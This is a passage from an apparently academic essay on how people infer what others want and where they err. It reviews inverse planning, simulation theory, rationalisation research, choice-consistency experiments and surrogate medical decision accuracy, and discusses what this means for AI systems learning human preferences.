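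Carelessness can't explain the friend's repeated overspending. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman extended inverse planning to people who have false beliefs, plan badly or discount the future hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounters give too much weight to immediate rewards. In a simple version, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in hours.

Suppose a slice of cake gives a woman 4 units of pleasure immediately, and a bowl of soup gives her 6 units of benefit an hour after she orders it. At the counter, the cake is worth 4 and the soup 6/2 = 3, so she buys the cake. Three hours earlier, the cake was worth 4/4 = 1 and the soup 6/5 = 1.2, so she would have planned to buy the soup. An observer who knows her plan and her purchase can explain both with one set of wants and one weakness. Under the simpler noisy choice rule, he would have to treat either the plan or the purchase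 as a random slip, or suppose that her tastes had changed.

This is a formal version of "she wants to, but she is bad at it". It still relies on a normative assumption, because it treats the undiscounted numbers as what she wants and the discounting as her failure.

Gates and colleagues suggest another way observers might separate wants from biases. A bias could give one option a head start, as when someone tends to take whatever is on the right, while a want affects how fast the evidence builds up. An extremely quick choice might then reflect the head start and be weak evidence of what the person likes. Their experiment did not test whether people make this distinction, because they balanced the items' positions to keep such biases out.

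### Using oneself as the model

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed the simulation account in the 1980s. Goldman argued in "Interpretation Psychologized" that people understand others by applying their own decision-making to the other person's situation. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review of psychological and computational research, contrasts simulation with the "theory-theory" of Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, which holds that people use rules or causal reasoning about how minds work.

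To explain the walk to café B by simulation, the observer imagines being on that street with different tastes and notices which ones would take her past café A. She needs no formula for how people choose, because she makes the choice herself. Simulation could supply the forward model that Bayes' rule requires, so someone could accept both accounts. The disagreement is about whether the forward model is knowledge about people in general or the observer's own way of choosing.

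Simulation would also explain why people rarely consider that someone's behavior might be self-defeating. The observer generally acts on her own wants, at least as far as she can tell. When she imagines loving café A, she imagines going in, so it doesn't occur to her that someone might walk past because they love it.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions when the observer has a bias she doesn't know about. The chocolate buyer, whose estimate rose by a tenth of the number she wrote down, paid 12 for a box after writing down 80 but not after writing down 10. An observer who assumes the buyer chooses well will find this hard to explain, since the first choice implies that the box is worth at least 12 to the buyer and the second implies that it is worth less.

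An observer who simulates the buyer and has the same bias will be swayed by the numbers too. She will find that she would make both choices if the box were worth anything between 4 and 11 to her, a range that includes the true value of 10. She has allowed for the bias without knowing that it exists, so she could be right about what the buyer wants and still be unable to say that the buyer made a mistake.

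### Armstrong's two modules

Armstrong proposed an account of his own to explain why so many people reject his theorem at first. He suggests that people have an empathy module, E, which estimates what someone wants from her behaviour, and a prediction module, P, which uses that estimate to predict what she will do next. Because evolution had little reason to build a different module for each person, two observers H and J who know the same history h of a third person, K, reach similar estimates:

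E_H(h) ≈ E_J(h)

K can apply the same module to himself, with the advantage that he knows his own deliberations, and he reaches a similar answer. This would explain why people often agree when others tell them what they want, and why predictions based on such estimates tend to come true.

If Armstrong is right, neither fact is independent evidence that the estimates are correct. K checks other people's estimates against the output of a module with the same design as theirs. The prediction module developed together with the empathy module, so it can make accurate predictions from that module's output even if the output is wrong. A hypothetical species could have empathy modules that reverse every want and prediction modules that assume everyone defeats their own aims. The two reversals would cancel out, as they do in the negated decomposition, and its members would predict one another as well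 as we do.

Armstrong's account is a sketch without experimental support, and it leaves open whether the empathy module applies a theory or runs a simulation. But it requires people to estimate what others want before predicting their behaviour, contrary to the retrofitting objection.

Evolution may not be the only reason for the similarity. The same review cites a study of 1,116 five-year-old twins in which differences in theory of mind depended more on environment than on genes. It also cites research showing that children develop theory of mind earlier if their parents often talk about mental states. The twin study looked at differences between children, so evolution could still have given them the same basic ability. But children who grow up hearing similar explanations of behaviour could also learn to give similar ones.

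### What could tell the accounts apart

Some findings fit both accounts, even when they seem to favour one. In a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children who fail tend to name the place where they themselves know it is. A simulation theorist would say they cannot set aside their own knowledge, while a theory-theorist would say they have not yet learned that beliefs can be false.

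Another experiment asked children to aim a toy gun at one of six targets while the experimenter secretly controlled which one they hit. Typical four-year-olds could still report which target they had meant to hit, but autistic children named the one they had hit. Autistic children in other studies also had trouble with other people's beliefs. Both difficulties could arise because people understand others by drawing on knowledge of their own minds, or because the children use one faulty theory for themselves and everyone else.

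People's surprise at cognitive biases may be better evidence that they predict others using a theory rather than by simulation. If observers predicted others by running their own decision-making, they should expect others to share their biases, and the results of the anchoring experiments would seem obvious. Baker and colleagues think these results are striking because people assume that others are rational, even when they are not. The assumption does little harm when observers watch someone walk to food, an ancient activity that people plan well, but observers may also apply it to activities that people plan badly. A defender of simulation could reply that imagining having written down 80 may not have the same effect as writing it, in which case the simulation would miss the bias too.

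The model-fitting experiments cannot settle the question, because their designs remove an effect that might distinguish the accounts. If observers use their own decision-making to work out what others want, their own tastes should influence their answers. Baker and colleagues shuffled the names of the trucks, Jern and colleagues identified items by letters, and Gates and colleagues used bowls marked A, B and C. This kept the participants' tastes from distorting the results, but it also hid any sign of simulation. Even if the participants' tastes had affected their answers, a theory-theorist could account for this in the factor P(u, β), since it is reasonable to expect others to like what one likes oneself.

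A good fit also doesn't show which steps people use to reach their judgments. Baker and colleagues call their model a "computational-level" claim, meaning it concerns the problem people solve and the answers they reach. Their program considers every combination of beliefs and wants together. A person might instead start with a guess about the student's beliefs, infer his wants from the whole path, and then use those wants to revise the guess. Gates and colleagues found that another model of decision-making, the linear ballistic accumulator, fitted their first two experiments just as well as drift diffusion. The two models make different predictions for choices faster than three seconds, but their participants never saw choices that fast.

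The correlations in the food-truck experiments also describe average ratings, and an average can follow Bayes' rule even when individuals do not. If half the participants considered only which truck the student ended up at, and the other half only how far he walked, their average might resemble the output of a model that uses both. The correlations measure how well a model matches people's judgements, whether or not those judgements are correct. The student in the animations had no real wants, so the experiments could not test whether participants were right about him.

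## Whether the judgement is added after the prediction

On both the inverse planning and the simulation account, people work out what someone wants and can then use the answer to predict what she will do. The sceptic on the forum suggested the reverse, that people predict first and add a story about wants and rationality later. Applied to the friend who overspends, this retrofitting objection could mean any of three things:

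- *Order.* Her acquaintances expect her to be broke by the twenty-fifth without first attributing any wants to her.
- *Access.* They cannot tell by introspection how they reached the verdict that she wants to save but is bad at it.
- *Content.* Nothing that produced her overspending corresponds to the want or the mistake they describe.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. A newsagent expects a regular customer at eight because he always comes at eight. Later she decides that he comes for the crossword. If she remembers that this explanation came after the prediction, and she is right about the crossword, only the order claim is true of her. A guest at a party senses that a colleague wants to leave, and so expects her to look for her coat. He is right but doesn't know what cue he noticed, so only the access claim is true of him. A chess player predicts her computer's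 moves by supposing that it wants her queen, and she can say exactly why she supposes this. If the program just looks up each position in a stored list of moves, only the content claim is true of her judgement.

### Predicting without attributing wants

If people attribute wants first, changing the want they attribute should change their predictions. If they predict first, they should make the same predictions even when something prevents them from attributing wants. The friend's monthly routine cannot show which is true, because everyone who has watched it expects her to run out of money, whatever they think she wants.

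People who explain a person's spending differently could make different predictions about what that person will do in a new situation. Suppose a woman runs out of money every month, and her bank offers an account that locks money away until the end of the year. Acquaintances who think she wants to save but is bad at it should expect her to be tempted, while those who think she just loves shopping should expect her to ignore the offer. Someone who has only noticed that her money runs out has little basis for a prediction. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same bank statements, telling one group that she wants to save and the other that she doesn't, and comparing their predictions.

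Johnson and Rips (2014), in *Predicting Behavior from the World*, came closer to blocking attribution, although they blocked the attribution of beliefs, not wants. In their first experiment, participants read about Jill, who wants her hair to smell of apples and is choosing between three shampoos with a 70, 50 and 30 per cent chance of producing the smell. Some participants read that Jill knows these figures. Others read that she wrongly believes all three have a 70 per cent chance, which gives her no reason to prefer one over another.

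Participants then rated how much Jill's choice needed explaining. Those who knew she was mistaken should have found all three choices equally unremarkable, but they thought choosing the 50 per cent shampoo needed more explanation than choosing the 70 per cent one.

The second experiment asked for predictions directly. A gardener called Angie wants her shrub's flowers to turn red, and three fertilisers have a 70, 50 and 10 per cent chance of doing it. This table shows how much likelier participants thought she was to choose the better of two options, in standard deviations:

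| | 70% over 50% | 50% over 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Angie knows the figures | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| Angie does not know them | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Johnson and Rips conclude that people sometimes assume others will take the most efficient route to their goal, without considering their beliefs. An observer who thinks this way picks out the best option but has no reason to rank the others, which would explain why the last figure in the table does not differ reliably from zero. Infants also seem to expect efficient action before they understand beliefs.

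Another explanation is the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they imagine someone who doesn't know it. Johnson and Rips reply that participants who made this error would also have favoured the 50 per cent fertiliser over the 10 per cent one. But the error might be partial. Angie's ignorance shrank the gap between the top two fertilisers to about a fifth, from 2.06 to 0.43. If the remaining gap came from participants' own knowledge, the gap between the bottom two should have shrunk by roughly the same proportion, from 1.20 to about 0.25. An experiment with the 47 participants in this condition would miss a gap that small more often than it would detect it.

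In another version, the worst option was to apply nothing. Participants now thought that even an ignorant Angie was clearly less likely to choose it than the 50 per cent fertiliser. Johnson and Rips attribute this to the visible difference between acting and doing nothing, which an observer can notice without considering her mind. But someone thinking about using fertiliser presumably believes that it does something, so participants could have reached the same answer by considering her beliefs.

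Even if Johnson and Rips are right about beliefs, their results do not support the order claim about wants. They told participants what Jill and Angie wanted, and the 70 per cent shampoo is the best choice only for someone who wants her hair to smell of apples. If Jill hated the smell, the most efficient choice would be the 30 per cent shampoo. An observer who predicts a person's choice by assuming efficiency must therefore also know or assume what that person wants.

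Their third experiment is closer to retrofitting. Jill now wants her hair *not* to smell of apples, but chooses the shampoo that makes the smell more likely. When she knew the odds, participants held her more responsible for the smell than when she had no preference about it. Johnson and Rips suggest that participants assumed she also wanted something else, such as to save money, which would make her choice sensible. If so, they attributed the want after the behaviour, to explain it. But the evidence is indirect, because participants rated her responsibility and did not say what else she might have wanted. They may simply have blamed her for ignoring odds she knew.

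When Jill did not know the odds, participants held her no more responsible than when she had no preference. Johnson and Rips infer from this that participants were not thinking about her mind. But the result fits equally well with the view that they were, since an observer who keeps track of what Jill knows will see nothing odd in her choosing the wrong shampoo by accident.

### Roles and stereotypes

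People seem to make some everyday predictions without attributing beliefs or wants to anyone. A diner expects the waiter to bring a menu whether she thinks he loves the job or plans to resign that evening. Changing the want she attributes to him doesn't change her prediction, as the order claim requires.

iCog's *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds* attributes a general version of this idea to the philosopher Kristin Andrews and others, who suggest that stereotyping and mindreading may be alternative strategies for predicting behaviour. On this view, knowing that someone is a waiter, or a liberal, or a regular who always orders the same coffee, could be enough to predict what he will do. An observer might then never ask what he wants, or might ask only when he does something unexpected, such as sitting down at the diner's table.

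The philosopher Evan Westra disagrees about what stereotypes do. He argues that people who apply a stereotype quickly attribute character traits to someone based on his social group, then use those traits to infer his mental states. The diner would think of waiters as attentive, infer that this one wants to look after his customers, and so expect him to bring the menu. She would make the same prediction from the role alone, so being right about the menu is no evidence for either view. But if she learns that this waiter is lazy and indifferent, her expectation should weaken on Westra's account, whereas if she predicts from the role alone, it should hold until she sees him neglect a table.

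Stereotypes and habits probably explain many predictions about the friend, including the prediction that she will run out of money again. But her acquaintances also say that she wants to save. If they only added wants that matched their predictions, they would say that she wants to spend.

### How quickly people see a want

If people attribute wants only after they have finished predicting and watching, wants should come to mind late. *Is There a Hierarchy of Social Inferences?* (Malle and Holbrook, 2012) measured how often and how quickly people make four kinds of inference about the same behaviour.

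Participants read sentences or watched short videos showing 36 everyday actions. After each one, a one-word question appeared on the screen, and they answered whether they had detected an intentional action, a goal, a thought or a personality trait. Malle and Holbrook timed the answers and asked anyone who reported a goal, thought or trait to say what it was. In the fifth study, participants knew in advance what to look for and stopped the video as soon as they found it. The table gives results from three of the five studies. Its times are measured from when the question appeared, except in the last column, where they are measured from the start of the video.

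| Inference | Sentences: found | Sentences: time | Videos: found | Videos: time | Time to stop video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | 84% | 1.57 s | 85% | 1.33 s | 3.53 s |
| Want | 82% | 1.64 s | 89% | 1.30 s | 3.60 s |
| Belief | 69% | 1.70 s | 72% | 1.42 s | 3.92 s |
| Personality | 46% | 1.80 s | 42% | 1.53 s | 4.60 s |

Participants identified what a person wanted about as quickly as they recognised that an action was intentional. They took longer to identify beliefs, and longer still to identify personality. The order was the same when Malle and Holbrook reworded the questions. In the last study, participants stopped the videos about halfway through, on average, so they could often name a goal before the action was over. This counts against the idea that people think of wants only after seeing the whole action.

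Malle and Holbrook's study does not rule out other versions of the order claim. They did not ask anyone to predict anything, so a prediction might have come to mind even sooner than the want. They also asked for wants explicitly, and people who are not looking for a goal may not think of one.

Another difficulty is that a want and a prediction can be nearly the same thought. The researchers chose twelve of the 36 actions because they suggested a clear goal, and in nine of these the goal was itself an action, such as washing the car or going to bed. If someone sees a man carry a bucket towards his car and says that the man wants to wash it, they have also said what he will do next. Asking which judgement came first may make little sense here. It makes more sense for the friend, because people do not expect her to save.

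There is more reason to suspect that people infer the want late when an action is unusual. One of the sentences described a plumber who slips an extra $50 into his wife's purse. Participants took 1.1 seconds on average to confirm that he meant to do it, but 1.8 seconds to say that they had found a goal. They could tell that he had acted on purpose before they could say what the purpose was. If people have to search for a want in such cases, they could choose one that makes a good story.

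None of the four questions was about how well the person was pursuing his goal. "She is bad with money" is more like a personality trait than a want, and people inferred traits most slowly and least often, except when the action had been chosen to suggest one. People may therefore see what the friend wants fairly quickly and decide only later that she is bad at getting it. This is a guess, since the study included no one who was failing at anything. If it is right, judgements of what she wants and of how well she pursues it could differ in how far people add them after the prediction.

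### What people can report about their own judging

The forum's defender of introspection said that anyone can watch themselves judging in real time. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known case against this kind of confidence in 1977. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) summarises their case in three points. People are often unaware of what caused their behaviour. When asked to explain it, they answer from a folk theory about what usually causes such behaviour. And when they get the cause right, they have usually inferred it rather than observed it through introspection.

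The last point shows why the access claim does not support the content claim. A man who says he snapped at his children because he was tired may be unable to observe the cause directly. He may only know that tired people are short-tempered and that he slept badly, but his explanation is still correct.

Later experiments misled people about their own choices. To show how detailed and elaborate people's justifications can be, Cushman cites a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. In a related experiment in 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues tricked participants into believing that they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants' preferences then shifted toward the destination they thought they had chosen.

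When someone freely picks Greece and then rates it higher than before, her choice may have revealed a liking that the first rating missed. The trick in the 2010 experiment rules out this explanation, because the participants had made no real choice that could reveal a liking. Some researchers are less impressed by this literature as a whole, including Stafford, who objects to it in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, a reply to Cushman.

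These findings concern how people explain their own behaviour, but they bear on judgements of others in two ways. First, judging the friend is something the acquaintance does, so if people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour, she may misidentify what led her to the verdict. She might say that the friend's complaints about her balance persuaded her, when she was actually persuaded by how much she would hate to be broke herself. The experiments on choices make this plausible but do not test it.

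A direct test would vary something known to affect how people judge others, then ask participants what had influenced them. For example, Gates and colleagues found that people infer a weaker preference when someone takes longer to choose. If participants showed this effect but denied paying attention to the time, that would be evidence for the access claim about judging others. If most of them mentioned the time, that would be evidence that people have some access to how they judge.

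In Malle and Holbrook's second study, 11 per cent of the explanations participants gave did not match the question. In two thirds of these mismatches, participants named a want when the question was about something else, such as what the person was thinking. This is a small hint that people may be able to say what they have concluded about someone without reliably telling one kind of conclusion from another. But clearer instructions and video clips reduced the mismatches to 5 per cent or less in the next two studies, so the task caused some of them.

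The second way concerns whether the judgements are accurate. In 1967, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people explain their own behaviour the same way they explain other people's, by observing it and inferring the mental states behind it. If he was right, people who invent reasons for their own choices probably invent reasons for other people's too, with less information to check those reasons against.

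Cushman accepts much of this but thinks Bem missed that people who choose an item also choose it more often in future, as well as reporting that they like it more. The invented preference becomes a real one. Judging oneself, unlike judging others, can therefore directly change the preference being judged. A woman who decides that she must prefer Greece can come to prefer it as a result, but if her neighbour decides that she prefers it, her preference doesn't change unless he tells her and she believes him.

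### Invented reasons that are still useful

Cushman's theory is the most developed version of the content claim, although he presents it as a defence of rationalisation. He defines rationalising as constructing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often then adopt those beliefs and desires. He asks why evolution would have produced minds that do this, since a person who walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that the cookies must be there.

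Cushman answers that instinct, habit and social norms also cause behaviour, alongside reasons and mistakes. These tend to produce useful actions without representing why the actions are useful. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back has no belief that heights are dangerous. If she then concludes from her own behaviour that they are, she is wrong about why she pulled back but has learned something true. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

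He extends the idea to judgements about others with an example from Fiji, where a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of the forbidden kinds are toxic, but a few are harmless relatives of the toxic ones. Most mothers avoid them only because of the norm. An observer who assumes that the mothers are acting on reasons will infer that they believe the seafood is dangerous, and may come to believe it herself.

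Suppose the taboo covers eleven kinds of seafood, eight of them toxic. The observer who concludes that all eleven are dangerous is right about eight, but she is wrong about why the mothers avoid any of them.

Cushman describes the structure of the inference with two functions. Natural selection shapes an instinct according to what promotes survival and reproduction in a given environment:

f(fitness, environment) = policy

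The observer runs the process backwards, but gets different things out of it:

f⁻¹(policy) = desires, beliefs

Fitness and the environment are facts about the world, while desires and beliefs are mental states. In the terms of the friend example, the observer infers a reward function by inverting a planner that the person wasn't using. Behaviour alone also isn't enough to determine the answer. Someone who finds herself recoiling from a snake could conclude that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows, and Cushman relies on the person's prior knowledge to rule out the crossbows.

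As evidence that people treat others this way, Cushman points to their apparent strong bias towards seeing behaviour as reasoned. He cites a 2016 study by Samuel Gershman and colleagues in which people attributed others' actions to goal-directed reasoning far more often than such reasoning caused them. He adds that demonstrations of automatic behaviour surprise people, much as cognitive biases do. Psychologists have done almost no research on how ordinary people think about instinct and habit in others, so the bias may be smaller than it looks.

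Cushman's theory explains why an observer might see a shopping habit and conclude that the friend loves shopping. It does not explain why her acquaintances say that she wants to save, because they treat most of her behaviour as a failure and look elsewhere for what she wants. Cushman discusses such cases only briefly. He expects that someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will dismiss the jump as a misfire rather than conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. A rule for dismissing behaviour in this way would be a normative assumption, and Cushman says that nobody has yet worked out how to formalise it.

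### What Cushman's critics say

In one of the 26 replies that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier accept that rationalisation is an adaptation but think it evolved to protect people's reputations. They argue that if it served to improve decisions, an audience should make little difference to how much people rationalise, and the resulting beliefs should generally be accurate. But they cite experiments in which people rationalise less in private, and others in which people persuade themselves that a boring task was not so boring.

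They also describe a study by Donnel Briley and colleagues from 2000, in which participants in Hong Kong and the United States had to give reasons for their choices. Giving reasons made the Hong Kong participants more likely to choose a compromise option and the Americans less likely to. Both groups shifted towards the choice that would be more acceptable in their own culture. It is hard to see why asking for reasons would push the two groups in opposite directions if the reasons had only served to extract information from instincts and habits.

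Altay and Mercier write about people explaining themselves, but people also judge others in front of an audience. Saying that a friend "wants to save but is bad at it" is kinder than saying she "doesn't care whether she can pay the rent". If reputation shapes these judgements, someone with the same evidence may give one judgement to the friend's mother and a different one to her landlord.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach object to one part of the theory. They agree that people construct reasons for instincts and norms, but argue that successful habits already have real reasons. Someone who habitually switches on the light when entering a dark room developed the habit because she wanted to see, and she still wants to, so it is correct to attribute that want to her. If the friend's shopping began as something she enjoyed, an observer who says that she wants to shop may be describing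 a real want. But the want may also have faded while the habit continued, and her behaviour might look the same for some time.

Other critics doubt that the fictions are as useful as Cushman says. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that they put errors into the picture of the world that people need for planning. Sarnecka, by contrast, argues that rationalisation sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, but that its main benefit is social, because it makes people more predictable and therefore more attractive as partners. *Letting rationalizations out of the box* (2020) questions the division into beliefs and desires on which the theory rests. If that division is wrong, dividing a person into a planner and a reward function may be wrong for similar reasons.

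The social accounts suggest how an invented explanation could come to predict a person's behaviour. Altay and Mercier point out that people who give reasons for their actions commit themselves to acting on those reasons in future, and lose standing if they do not. Suppose the friend explains an unusually frugal month by saying that she is trying to save, when in fact she was ill and stayed at home. If she has told enough people, she may start saving to live up to her explanation, and predictions based on the want she invented will begin to be correct.

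### What an AI would lose

If the order claim is true, an AI could predict the friend's spending without any view about what she wants, and a copied judgement would not improve the forecast. But even an observer who could predict everything she will do would need the judgement to decide how to help her.

The access claim would matter to anyone who tried to build the AI by interviewing people about how they judge. Their answers would describe how they believe they judge, and a program that followed those answers might reach different verdicts from theirs. A programmer could avoid this problem by collecting people's verdicts and the circumstances in which they gave them, and ignoring their explanations.

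Even the content claim would not prevent copying. If people retrofit in a stable way, the same behaviour in the same circumstances leads to the same story, and a machine can learn that connection from examples. The circumstances might have to include the audience, because a system trained only on what people say to the friend's face could learn tact along with judgement, with no way to separate the two.

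We could no longer assume that the copy reveals what the friend wants. Suppose the AI controls her bank account and moves £200 into savings on payday because her acquaintances would say that she wants to save. If they are right, the AI has helped her overcome a weakness. If "wants to save" is only a story they tell about her spending, the AI has put £200 out of her reach because of that story. The acquaintances would approve in both cases, so we can't tell from their approval which has happened.

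Cushman's useful fictions are of limited help here. They benefit the observer, who learns from other people's behaviour what to believe and pursue, and Cushman measures that benefit by biological fitness. An AI that learned from the Fijian taboo to keep toxic fish away from a pregnant woman would do her good, even if it was wrong about why she avoided them. But its reason for acting would be that the fish are toxic, which it could check without knowing anything about her mind. Similarly, an AI might justify moving the £200 by showing that the friend will need it for the rent, or that she has promised herself to save it. Either would be a reason to act, but it would not have come from the acquaintances' verdict.

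## How far people agree, and whether there is anything to be right about

If an AI moves £200 into savings because the friend's acquaintances would approve, it relies on those acquaintances agreeing with one another, and it helps her only if they are right. People do seem to agree in some cases. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong lists three judgements that he expects most people to accept, including the person judged. Someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Someone who is drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Someone close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Armstrong did no survey, but few readers would dispute these judgements.

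Such cases are easy partly because they leave much undecided. Two bystanders can agree that the man throwing the punch is angry without agreeing about what he wants or whether he will regret it. A commenter on the post pointed out that an outburst could be a friend's passing tantrum, a commitment to kill or a performance. Only the drunk's case involves judging competence, and there the bystanders can compare him with how he is when sober. They also have to make a normative assumption, which almost everyone accepts, that the sober man is the better guide to what he wants.

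### Hard cases

People agree less when they explain why someone acted as they did. Macmillan's *Culture*, a textbook chapter, describes a 1984 study in which the psychologist Joan Miller asked people in the United States and southern India to explain some everyday actions. Of the explanations that cited either the person or the situation, she calculated the share that cited the person's disposition, such as a personality trait or an attitude. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions* reports that this share was larger among Americans than among Hindus in India, and that the gap was wider for adults than for children. According to an article from the Goethe-Institut, American children aged eight to eleven cited personality in 13 per cent of their explanations and fifteen-year-olds in 30 per cent. Children apparently learn at least part of the habit of citing personality as they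 grow up.

Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng found something similar in *Culture and cause*. American and Chinese students perceived the causes of social events differently, but not the causes of physical events. English-language newspapers also explained crimes more by the criminal's disposition, and Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by his situation.

Neither study asked about wants or mistakes, but whether people explain an action by disposition or by situation can change how rational they judge someone to be. Suppose the friend spends all her savings in April. One acquaintance says she is careless with money. Another says that three of her cousins got married that month and she had to buy presents. The first attributes the spending to a fault in her planner, while the second sees it as a sensible response to family obligations. Both may still think she wants to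 save. The psychologist Angeline Lillard noted that research on everyday ideas about the mind draws mainly on people of European descent, so agreement among the participants may not extend to everyone else.

People also disagree about what choosing well requires, even after they have heard the arguments. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices like the following to Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of rational choice. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the table gives the prizes in millions of pounds:

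| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever option they take. In both the choice between A and B and the choice between C and D, that means ignoring tickets 12 to 100. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, so anyone who takes A over B should take C over D, but many people take A and D. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage himself violated the principle when he first faced the problem, and then convinced himself that he had made an error.

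Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. Only A guarantees a million, and someone might value certainty or dread going home with nothing after turning down a million. He and Savage disagreed about whether the same pair of choices showed a mistake or a preference. People could disagree in the same way about a buyer who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people choices of this kind, showed each of them an argument for choosing differently and let them choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the prizes were imaginary, but in a later repetition with 147 people and real payments, violations were also about as common after the arguments as before.

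In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow before testing whether they followed them. The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules, such as transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C). For each rule, participants could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. They might be paid according to the result, so they had a reason to adopt only rules they liked. About 85 per cent adopted any given rule. Only about 10 per cent adopted its deliberately silly opposite, such as choosing C over A, so participants were not just accepting whatever the researchers offered.

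The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had declined it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be chance. Finally, the researchers showed each participant the rule beside the choices that broke it, and let her change her choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. This table shows what happened for each of the six rules, for all six together and for the silly opposites:

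| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way if the same two options come up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of every higher prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
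| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Silly opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake when the person changes it to fit a rule she still endorses. By that test, most violations of transitivity were mistakes. Branch independence is the closest of the six rules to Savage's principle. Under this rule, if two lotteries share a part, replacing it with the same thing in both should not change which one you prefer. Replacing the million on tickets 12 to 100 with nothing, for example, turns A and B into C and D. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 55 per cent of violations, which favours Savage, but there were only 22 violations. Under the related independence rule, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one you prefer. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in only a third of violations,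 and in 63 per cent they kept their choices, whether or not they also kept the rule. The results for independence are therefore closer to those of Slovic and Tversky. However, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) treats the two methods as rivals, since one introduces the rules in abstract terms and the other confronts people directly.

Some of the revising was probably obedience, because participants also changed their choices to fit a silly rule in 20 per cent of cases. The problem was worse in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit each rule in 31 per cent of violations. If people revise their choices to fit a silly rule as often as a sensible one, their revisions are poor evidence of what they think is a mistake. In this follow-up, people who scored below average on a test of reflective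 thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the independence rule, while those who scored above average did both about equally often.

Even a sincere revision has two possible explanations: the woman may have been wrong about what she wanted, or seeing the conflict may have given her a new wish to be consistent. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule were the ones she had found hardest to make, so perhaps she had no settled preference and let the rule decide. Nielsen and Rehbeck take no position on how the mistakes arise. They assume the later choice better expresses what a person wants because the person made it with more information. This is a sensible normative assumption, but the revisions cannot test it.

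### Checking judgements against what people say

Researchers can check judgements about what someone wants against that person's own answers, and they have done this most thoroughly for medical decisions. When a patient is unconscious, American doctors usually ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. To test how well relatives do this, researchers ask patients who can still answer whether they would want, for example, resuscitation during a long coma. They then separately ask the relatives to guess the patients' answers.

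David Shalowitz and colleagues' *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

The surrogates' accuracy is better compared with that of someone who knows only what people in general want than with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, wrote a crude rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse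 it. They tested the rule on the scenarios from the earlier studies that supplied enough information. The rule, which used no information about the individual patient, was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent.

Agreement can therefore be high even when the surrogate has little insight into the patient. In an extreme example, a study of stroke treatment whose title also begins *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients said they would take a clot-dissolving drug rather than have no treatment. Surrogates gave the right answer for 192 of the 200 patients (96 per cent), but answering "yes" for every patient would have been right 195 times. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who chose no treatment.

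A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to expect by chance. Surrogates and patients each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so unrelated answers would still match about 95.1 per cent of the time:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This was the highest value in the study's four scenarios, and the lowest was −0.02.

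Results vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, puts the median agreement at 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100. It also includes studies in which surrogates did better after a discussion of the patient's values, contrary to the 2006 review. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper about older couples, summarises research in which discussion mainly made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know".

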